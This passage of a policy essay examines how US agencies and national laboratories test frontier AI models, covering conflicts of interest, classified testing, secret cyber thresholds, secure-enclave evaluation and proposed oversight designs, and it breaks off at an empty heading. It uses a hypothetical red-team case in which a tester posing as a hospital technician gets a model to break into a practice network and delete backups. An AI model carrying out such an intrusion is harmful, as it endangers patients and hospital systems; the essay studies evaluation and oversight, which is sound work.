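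People who move from AI developers into government can bring testers badly needed knowledge of how developers work. Moves in the other direction are riskier, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on its model long before applying. A federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. The law doesn't cover a contractor's staff, so a laboratory has to rely on its own policies. GAO reviewed such policies in 2008, long before AI companies were offering millions of dollars in stock.

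Tech Force is designed to include such moves. Companies including OpenAI and Microsoft nominate employees for government stints and promise to consider the program's alumni for jobs. The Energy Department is using the program for ordinary software work, where these ties do little harm. It would be a poor way to staff a team that tests those companies' models, unless the department kept each person from testing the models of her past and likely future employers.

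### Can testers know the models without the ties?

The best defense of these ties is that testers need experience with frontier models to test them well. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) quotes Jonas Actor, who works on machine learning at Sandia, as saying after the 2025 session that he had "a much better grasp of the abilities and limitations" of language models. A tester who doesn't know how to prompt a model will underestimate what it can do, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Some work also requires both sides. The classifier in Claude needed Anthropic to install it and NNSA to supply the list of nuclear warning signs.

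This argument justifies access to models and regular contact with the engineers who build them, but not everything that has come with them. Laboratory scientists would have learned just as much in February 2025 if developers had been unable to veto the naming of models in publications. A laboratory can gain much of its working knowledge by paying the normal price for access, or by practicing on open-weight models, which need no agreement. It needs a developer's cooperation only for unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, and CAISI gets those through testing agreements that don't require it to be the developer's research partner.

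Partnerships also tend to mix testing with sales, which makes the results harder to trust. When Axios reported on the NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude in November 2024, it noted that AI companies were racing for government contracts and that Anthropic had announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon the week before. A year later, Anthropic cited both the nuclear classifier and the spread of Claude at Livermore as past projects on which it hoped to build a larger partnership with the department. Both projects may be good, but a bad result in the classifier work would have made it harder to expand the use of Claude at Livermore.

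### What evidence there is of bias

No public case shows a national laboratory softening a finding to please an AI developer. There is some reason to think that scientists speak freely, since Brookhaven published its staff's complaints about OpenAI's models and Rajamanickam, a Sandia researcher, called commercial models inadequate for his work. These criticisms were fairly safe, however, because they concerned how useful the models were, and Rajamanickam was also making the case for his own project. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon would harm the developer far more.

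The nuclear classifier has drawn the sharpest outside criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* gives her argument that a model contains only what it learned from its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That may underrate what a model can do by combining public information, and the classifier can also detect a user's intentions. Still, only the NNSA's unpublished red teaming could answer her question of whether there is anything to protect. Anthropic told FedScoop that the classifier was performing well in use, but outsiders have no independent result to compare with that.

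A sponsor could check for bias fairly cheaply. It could remove the model's name from 100 answers to dangerous questions, then have scientists at a partner laboratory and equally qualified scientists with no tie to the developer grade them separately. If the partner's scientists marked ten answers as dangerous, the independent scientists might mark the same ten and eight more. If both groups had the same standards, all eight disagreements would go the same way less than 1 percent of the time. The partner's scientists might still recognize the model by its style, and the groups might differ because of their scientific training rather than loyalty to the developer, but the comparison would still be more informative than any public evidence.

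## Testing in classified settings

A sponsor couldn't easily run that kind of blind comparison on the NNSA's nuclear tests, because few qualified scientists outside the weapons laboratories are allowed to see the answers. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a job that requires the information. Testers with this access can ask a model questions that nobody else can ask, but people outside have little to check the testers' conclusions against.

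### What secrecy makes possible

If Los Alamos used only public material to test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, a perfect score might show little more than the model's knowledge of textbooks. With classified material, the physicists can ask about problems that delayed real weapons programs and check the answers against what worked. Similarly, the NSA can test a model's hacking ability on a practice network built around methods it has seen foreign intruders use, including methods that no company has reported.

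Keeping test questions secret also keeps them out of training data. If a test's questions and answers have appeared online, a model may have learned them in training, a problem known as contamination. For example, if 50 of a test's 200 questions have leaked, a model that would otherwise answer 60 percent correctly could get all 50 leaked questions and 90 of the other 150 right, for a score of 70 percent.

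A tester can prevent most leaks without classifying anything, as Scale did by keeping its chemistry questions private. Running a copy of the model on a classified network also keeps the questions off the developer's computers.

The third advantage is that classified reports can be more candid. Where a public report might have to describe a model as having "some ability to attack industrial equipment", a classified one can name the equipment, list the commands the model used, and identify the power companies at risk. The people fixing the problem need those details, but an attacker would want them too. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, adds that the government would want to keep such findings private anyway, because early knowledge of a model's hacking skills could help with its own cyber operations.

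### Restricted Data and a model's answers

Most government secrets become secret because an official classifies them, and the official can normally do this only with information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce. Nuclear information is different. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
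- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. No official has to stamp a document first.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not exempt the output of a language model. For example, a model trained entirely on public papers could be asked about arranging explosives around a plutonium core and combine several papers into a correct answer that the government has never declassified. On a plain reading of the act, that answer is Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even though nobody leaked a secret. It would then be in a company's logs, probably without the company knowing.

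The courts have never settled how far this law reaches. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's conclusions secret. The same question could arise many times a day with an AI model that draws such conclusions from unclassified material.

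The company can't simply ask a laboratory to check the logs, because the laboratory's response could reveal classified information. If a physicist read 50 answers and told the company to delete three, the company would know which three were right. For much the same reason, the Energy Department has a "no comment" policy that stops people with clearances from confirming or denying classified information that appears in public. A laboratory can avoid the problem by running the model on its own classified machine. For Anthropic's nuclear classifier, NNSA instead wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic could lawfully use.

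It is less clear whether the model itself is classified. If a model reliably produces Restricted Data, someone could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data, which would make every copy of the model classified. No agency is publicly known to have taken that position, and the classification would be nearly impossible to enforce for an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

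### What secrecy costs

Researchers found the bad advice in Active Site's biology trial because they could read the transcripts. Outsiders can't read the transcripts of a classified test. If the answer key were wrong on ten of 200 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95 percent, and only the people who wrote the key, or colleagues with clearances, could discover why.

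People who have both a security clearance and experience in getting the best out of frontier models are scarce, though there is no public count of them. The government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Those with a clearance must usually work in a room without a phone, the internet, or many of the software tools they use elsewhere. A shortage of qualified testers would tend to make tests miss dangerous abilities.

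Secrecy can also keep a developer from learning why its model did badly. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that developers without clearances may never see the results of the NSA's cyber assessments. If the NSA told a company only that its model had broken into 14 of 20 practice networks, the engineers could train the model to refuse more hacking requests, but that would frustrate honest security researchers and might not block the method that had worked. An engineer with a clearance could hear about the method but couldn't describe it to the colleagues who train the model.

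The public gets even less, perhaps just a statement that the model passed.

### Why the number of questions matters

Even a score can be hard to interpret if the tester withholds everything else. Suppose an agency announces that a model answered 90 percent of a secret test correctly. One standard way to calculate a 95 percent range for the model's true rate is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

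Here *p* is the score (0.9), *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96. The result depends heavily on *n*:

| Questions | Correct answers | 95% range for the true rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 80% scores at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 21% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | Less than 0.1% |

If the agency considers a model dangerous when it scores above 80 percent, the shorter test leaves real doubt about whether this model is dangerous, and the longer test removes almost all of it. Both ranges assume that the questions are independent. If a test's 200 questions were mostly rewordings of each other, its range would be closer to the one in the first row.

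Evaluators could publish the number of questions, how many tries the model got at each one, and whether its safeguards were on without revealing anything about the questions' content to an attacker. Under guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, explain what they did to draw out the model's abilities, and present headline findings that a non-specialist can understand, without leaving out the technical detail. Evaluators who reported only a pass or fail would follow almost none of this guidance.

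### The secret threshold in Executive Order 14409

The most important current case is the classified benchmark and threshold for cyber reviews under Executive Order 14409. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, predicted that the review would operate as a classified intelligence function rather than under public rules. An ordinary rulemaking would have required the agencies to publish proposed criteria and consider comments on them.

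The order requires neither secrecy nor publication for the voluntary framework, which covers how companies take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

The Protect Democracy Project filed its lawsuit over the framework on September 1, 2026, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, added that the framework had come to light only "very partly". On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

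| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential advice |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Confidential and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

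The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". No court is known to have ruled on that claim, and the public still doesn't know what the seven pages require.

The security argument for classifying the test itself is strong. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A foreign developer could also train a model on the tasks if it had them. The argument for classifying the threshold is weaker. A company that knew the threshold could keep a model just below it, but the order already lets a company ask whether its model is covered, and it could work out roughly where the threshold is by asking about several versions.

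Critics mostly object to the extent of the secrecy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts withholding details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. It argues that the secrecy invites suspicion, since people could attribute an approval to political favor or a rejection to a grudge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider has the knowledge to catch a mistake.

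Hickok compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison works better for the criteria than for the test questions, because publishing an exploit helps people break into computers, a risk that publishing a crash test doesn't carry.

The Semafor column defends the secrecy differently, arguing that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government more time to prepare for what is coming. If so, the public loses less from the secrecy than critics fear, but it also shouldn't be reassured by a completed review. According to CBS News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the review of the company's Astra model as "productive", which a reader could easily take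 to mean that the model had passed a safety test.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's own assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests a similar compromise for AI, with public screening criteria based on computing power or capabilities, and classified red teaming.

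A public screen would let a company know whether to expect a review. But someone has to test a model to learn how well it can hack, whereas anyone can read the length of an encryption key from a product's specifications. Computing power is easier to measure, but a small, efficient model might be better at hacking than a large one. The screen would therefore catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so the NSA would still need the power to designate models that fell below it.

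### Published methods with secret questions

The simplest partial remedy is to publish everything about a test except its questions and answers. Outsiders could then check whether the testers gave the model enough tries, scored it sensibly and compared its results with people's, but they still couldn't tell whether the questions were good.

Unclassified testers already describe their methods without giving away their questions. NIST reported in February 2026 that CAISI had sought public comment on draft practices for automated benchmarks, and DualChem has a public description but keeps its questions private. The agencies running the cyber reviews haven't published a comparable description.

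Testing bodies could also retire some questions each year and publish them. If outside experts found mistakes in three of 20 retired questions, they would have good reason to doubt the rest. This could work for questions about hacking, because a software flaw becomes much less sensitive once most users have installed the fix. It wouldn't work for questions based on Restricted Data, which, unlike many other secrets, isn't automatically declassified after a set number of years.

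### Cleared reviewers and second teams

An agency can also give clearances to outside experts and let them examine the whole test. JASON, the group of scientists that lost its Pentagon contract in 2019, has done this kind of work for decades. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' classified estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads last. JASON reported in an unclassified summary that most types would last at least 100 years, compared with the government's previous estimates of 45 to 60. The summary gave Congress useful information for deciding whether to pay for replacement warheads, without disclosing any warhead designs.

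There is no public record of a similar outside review of a classified AI test. Other agencies can join CAISI's classified tests, but their evaluators still work for the government or its contractors. Even a university professor would depend on an agency for her clearance and access, and an agency that disliked her conclusions could choose someone else next time.

Having a second team repeat the test is a stronger check than having a reviewer read the first team's report. The weapons laboratories have experience with independent checks, since Los Alamos and Livermore physicists review each other's work on warheads. Ideally the second team would write its own questions, because reusing the original ones would reveal a mistake in running the test but not a flawed question.

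If a model answered 90 percent of one laboratory's 200 questions correctly and 78 percent of another laboratory's 200, the gap of 12 percentage points would have a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 19 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. One set might be harder, or one answer key might be wrong. The laboratories could investigate and publish both scores and their findings without revealing any questions.

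Britain's AI Security Institute has been the nearest thing to a second testing team for frontier models. However, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

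The two teams could still produce independent results by testing in turn, provided the second team got the model in time. If the American review used all 30 days and the company then released the model, the British team would start after release. The British team also couldn't repeat the NSA's benchmark unless the NSA shared it, though it could run its own tests of the same abilities.

### Unclassified summaries

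A summary would help people who will never get a clearance. The details of a secret test vary a lot in how dangerous they would be to publish:

| Detail | Risk of publishing it | What outsiders could judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and correct answers | High | Whether the test was sound |
| Flaws the model found in real software | High until users install a fix | How serious its abilities are |
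| The score that triggers a designation | Moderate, because companies could aim just below it | Whether the agency treats companies alike |
| Number of questions and tries | Very low | How precise the score is |
| Model version and state of its safeguards | Low, but the developer may object before release | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
| Who reviewed the test | Low | How independent the check was |

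The information in the last three rows would fit on a single page. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The Pentagon's operational test office has long produced reports that Congress can release, and CAISI published assessments of models before officials told it to stop, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with classification. Both could still keep secrets while publishing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety are of "immense public consequence" and that the government should explain them publicly.

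The agency that ran the test chooses what to include in a summary, so it could describe 180 questions the model refused and leave out 20 that it answered dangerously. A reader couldn't detect the omission, but a reviewer with a clearance could compare the summary with the full report and sign a statement that it was fair. It is better still for the reviewers to write their own summary, as JASON's reviewers did.

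### Testing without exposing the data

The newest remedy is software for cases where a government tester doesn't want to show its questions to the developer and the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. On March 27, 2026, CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data that its owners won't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as testing AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security. The partners planned to use OpenMined's PySyft software and apply what they learned to voluntary standards. They haven't announced any results.

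The software has produced results elsewhere. It can coordinate tests in a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Such a test generally works like this:

1. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions.
2. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
3. The enclave produces cryptographic proof that it is running that program and nothing else.
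4. Each side then releases the key to its own material, and the program puts the questions to the model.
5. Only the output that both sides agreed on leaves the enclave.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial with Anthropic and staff of the British institute. The trial used GPT-2, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019, instead of one of Anthropic's own models. The test questions, which covered biology, were also public, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential. The trial showed that the parts could work together and identified unresolved security problems.

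In August 2026, Google DeepMind ran the first double-blind test in which both sides had real secrets to protect, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method as especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies.

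The pilot was a real advance on the earlier trial, but a modest test of security. Flash-Lite is one of Google's small models, so a thief would have gained much less from it than from a new flagship model. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud service, so the testers had to trust the enclave's hardware and design to keep Google out. Google sells this kind of secure computing and OpenMined makes the software, so both have reasons to describe the pilot favorably.

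A classified test would be harder. The Energy Department is unlikely to put questions based on Restricted Data in a commercial data center, however good the encryption. An enclave inside a laboratory's classified facility would probably be more promising. The developer could send its newest model there without worrying that someone would copy the weights, and the physicists could read the answers without any of them reaching the company's logs.

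An enclave could also help the public a little by producing a signed record that a particular version of a model got a particular score on a fixed set of 200 questions. This would make it hard to change the score or swap the model afterwards. But the record wouldn't show whether the questions were well written, so someone with a clearance would still have to read them.

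## Proposed arrangements for independent government testing

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, proposed that FFRDCs check the government's classified cyber tests of AI models. Rival proposals would give testing to the Energy Department, a stronger CAISSI, or auditors hired by developers. The proposals differ mainly in who chooses and pays the tester, who grants access to the model, who may publish the results, and who decides what to do about them.

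To see how much these differences matter, suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1, and the agency that sponsors the tester plans to give the model to its staff the same day. On May 4 the tester poses as a hospital technician and asks the model for help. In 12 of 40 attempts, the model breaks into a practice copy of a hospital's network and deletes the backups.

### FFRDCs as assessors under the executive order

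To separate the NSA's roles of setting and applying the standard under Executive Order 14409, the federation wants the Defense Department to name qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. It suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

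The centers would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that this would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That may be optimistic, because Congress caps the centers' staff time, so work on AI models would displace other work. If a center used 20 of the order's 30 days, the agencies would have only 10 days to decide.

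The proposal is vague about what the centers would assess. In one place they assess the evaluation standards, and in another they seem to assess the models. If one center did both, it would combine the two roles the federation wants to separate at the NSA. The department has four candidate centers, so it could have one review the benchmark and another run it.

The federation claims that these centers "hold no stake" in whether the NSA designates a model, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and they therefore don't rely on developers' money. The claim about money is mostly right, since businesses provide very little FFRDC research funding. But a sponsor can permit outside work, and a center can have ties to a developer without being paid. For example, the Software Engineering Institute wrote its 2024 advice on cyber evaluations with OpenAI staff. The department could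 reduce such conflicts of interest by barring a center from assessing any developer it works with.

A center can also have a stake through its sponsor, which the federation's argument doesn't cover. The Pentagon wants the latest models in use within 30 days of release. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the four suggested centers. That center, the Center for Communications and Computing, has done mathematical research for the agency for decades. If it reviewed the benchmark, it would be reviewing its sponsor's work.

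It is hard to predict whether a sponsor would prefer a low or a high threshold. The NSA might prefer a low one, because it wants access to as many models as possible. Officials who buy models for the military might prefer a high one, because designation could delay a model's delivery to them. These pressures wouldn't necessarily cancel out, since a center would face more pressure from the office that wrote its task order.

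In the hospital case, MITRE's engineers would report the 12 break-ins to the NSA. The director could designate the model, but the order gives the government no power to block a release, so the developer could go ahead on June 1. The Defense Department could go ahead too. MITRE would need a contracting officer's approval to publish anything. The plan would still improve on the current arrangement, because people outside the NSA would have seen the result and could object, at least privately, if officials misread or ignored it.

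The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to a model. Publishing them would make favoritism easier to spot but wouldn't show how a model had performed.

### What FedRAMP assessors do

The federation compares its plan to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government checks the security of cloud services before agencies put their data on them. At FedRAMP's traditional moderate level, a company must implement more than 325 security controls, such as encryption and limits on who can log in. An accredited outside organization then evaluates the service, and the company also needs a federal agency to sponsor it, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization*. Government officials use the assessor's evidence to decide whether the remaining risk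 is acceptable.

The federation's plan follows FedRAMP in leaving the final decision to officials, but not in having the cloud company hire and pay the assessor. Companies may soon have to report what they pay to the program, according to *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (Maynard, 2026). FedRAMP's payment arrangement resembles the one that produced so many false readings in Gujarat, although FedRAMP's assessors need accreditation and could lose it. An FFRDC that the government chose and paid would be more independent of the vendor than a FedRAMP assessor is.

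The comparison also makes the assessor's job sound easier than it would be. An assessor can usually establish whether a company encrypts its files, but can't establish in the same way how well a model could hack with a skilled person's guidance. FedRAMP is also moving toward faster checks that rely more on data the companies supply. The program finalized the rules for this version, called 20x, in June 2026, according to *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026).

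*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November the AI search company Perplexity became the first to complete the full 20x process in the class closest to the old moderate level. The certification concerns how Perplexity protects government data, so an agency would need a different test to find out whether the company's models could help someone attack a hospital.

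### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory through a program in the Energy Department. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join the program and hand over whatever the energy secretary needed for it, which could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that refused couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

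The bill solves the problem of access better than any voluntary arrangement. Testers with the weights could switch off a model's safeguards themselves instead of asking the company for a special version. The bill also counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so testers could find the hospital problem in February, early enough to fix it.

If testing found risks, the program would give the developer a formal report identifying them, but the bill would not stop a developer that had cooperated from deploying the model. Its ban on deployment applies only to a developer that fails to participate or supply what the secretary requests. In the hospital case, a company that had cooperated fully could release the model on June 1 despite the testers' warning. A company that withheld its code could be fined even if its model was harmless. The secretary would also send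 Congress a plan for federal oversight, drawing on the test results, within 360 days and update it every year.

That gap may be deliberate. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation, and the secretary's plan must recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program makes sense for that purpose, but in the meantime it would protect people from the models it tested only if developers voluntarily acted on the reports.

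The Energy Department, which would sponsor the program, would also have a stake in the results. It uses commercial models and promotes them through the Genesis Mission, so it might want the hospital model for its own laboratories. The bill calls for classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations, but only "to the extent feasible". It doesn't give anyone the right to publish results, specify any funding or mention the national laboratories, although the department would almost certainly use them.

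The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No vote appears to have followed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

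Two newer House bills include parts of the idea. The ATOMIC Act, described in KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, would have the national laboratories test models for nuclear risks and require companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years to give access. The bill draws on the laboratories' main strength, but a test for nuclear risks would probably miss the attack on the hospital.

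The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, goes further. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. A developer generally couldn't deploy the model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That objection is fair for most private firms but weaker for the FFRDCs, which have cleared staff.

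This bill is the strictest of the designs because it would let the NSA hold the hospital model back after June 1. It would also give the NSA even more of the unchecked authority that worries the federation. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so holding the model back could mean delaying something the department's own leaders were eager to have.

### A better funded and protected CAISSI

CAISI already has testing agreements with developers, and Congress could build on them. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill Obernolte helped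 write would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that House Republicans hope to pass it before January 3.

That is ten times the center's regular budget. At two evaluations a month, the center could spend about $4 million on each, enough to run more models on its own computers and hire people to investigate surprising results. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

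In 2026, the White House removed one of the center's directors after four days and had the center stop publishing its assessments. More money would not solve these problems, but Congress could give the center the same protections as the Pentagon's operational test office, including direct reports to Congress. Those protections did not prevent staff cuts at the test office. Congress could also require a public summary of each evaluation within, for example, 60 days of a model's release.

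In the hospital case, today's CAISSI would warn the developer and perhaps other agencies, and the public would probably hear nothing. With the added protections, congressional committees would also learn of the 12 break-ins in May. The protections would also make it much harder for the commerce secretary to suppress the result if the department itself planned to use the model.

Congress would still have to decide who could act on the test results. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A model that sometimes breaks into one hospital's computer systems might not meet that test, so the secretary could be unable to act on many serious dangers. A lower bar would let the secretary act on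 more of them, but would also give a political appointee more room to punish a disfavored company.

In September, Senate negotiators were debating proposals to let the secretary send government auditors to test a company's products and to give federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a release, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A judge would be independent of both the secretary and the developer, and could ask the testers to defend their result. But a contested hearing could easily last beyond June 1, so the law would need to specify whether the model stayed off the market in the meantime.

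### Auditors whom developers hire

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent private auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country.

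The Illinois audits start in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give its auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of documents it publishes in redacted form. The law also sets rules for publishing the audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois therefore does better on publication than any federal arrangement now in force.

The auditor, though, mainly checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework promised extra safeguards for any model that could attack a hospital, releasing the model without them would be a violation, but the auditor might have nothing to report if the framework didn't mention hospitals. An annual audit could also come months after June 1. The state's attorney general could then take the company to court, but the model would already be in use.

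The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. But the Illinois law requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, according to DLA Piper (2026). DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill that would go further by having the government license auditors. The FRONTIER Act would also license independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

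An auditor that could lose its license has a reason not to go easy on a client, provided the government rechecks some of its work. But the developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Congress could prevent that by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. All developers would contribute to the fund.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Its signatories include the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single test method. The accord says "it may make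 sense to codify these steps" eventually, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might see the hospital problem while the model was still in training, before any government tester received a copy, and could talk to the engineers and check whether their fix worked. This design could offer the best access and timing of all, but it depends on the company continuing to let the evaluator in.

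Under the accord, the 12 break-ins would be reported to the developer's board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Directors have good reason to act, since they could have to answer in court for an attack on a hospital, but they also have a duty to shareholders who may be expecting the June 1 release. The accord doesn't require the company to warn the government, so an agency planning to use the model would be wise to require the auditor's report in its contract.

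### How the weapons laboratories review each other

All of these designs rely on one tester getting the answer right, unlike the government's process for assessing its nuclear weapons. The government hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, and every year it has to decide without such tests whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable.

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of the warheads, and Sandia designs most of the other components. The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. President Clinton began the yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress later wrote it into law. In outline it works like this:

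1. Each laboratory examines the warheads it is responsible for, using inspections, non-nuclear experiments and computer simulations.
2. Los Alamos and Livermore scientists also assess each other's warheads.
3. Teams that include experts from other laboratories, which the law calls red teams, challenge the findings.
4. Each laboratory director writes an assessment, including a judgment on whether the country needs to resume explosive testing. The military commander in charge of nuclear forces writes a separate one.
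5. The energy and defense secretaries send these reports to the president, who sends them to Congress. The secretaries can add comments but can't change the reports.

The last step could transfer easily to AI. If the director of Los Alamos found the hospital problem, an energy secretary who wanted the model could use a covering letter to disagree with the finding, but couldn't reword "12 of 40 attempts" as "occasional vulnerabilities".

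The second step would also help because if Livermore ran its own 40 attempts and got 11 break-ins, an official would find it hard to blame the result on one team's odd methods.

Rivalry helps catch errors here because a physicist can gain standing by finding a mistake in the other laboratory's work, but it is less useful against errors that both laboratories have reason to make. Both get most of their money from the NNSA and want the government to keep spending on nuclear weapons, and the University of California is a partner in the companies that run them. Both laboratories also use commercial AI models and belong to the Genesis Mission's consortium, so they may be reluctant to upset a major developer.

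Outsiders can't easily measure how well the warhead assessments work, because the detailed reports are classified. The assessments have consistently found no technical need to resume explosive testing, which could mean that the warheads are sound and the reviews are good, or that the reviewers have become complacent.

Speed is also a difficulty, because developers replace models within months. Warheads stay in service for decades, so reviewers can spend a year on one assessment. Two laboratories could test a model at the same time and finish in a few weeks if both got the same version. They would probably have to wait until after release to exchange criticisms in full, which could still improve the next test.

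### The designs compared

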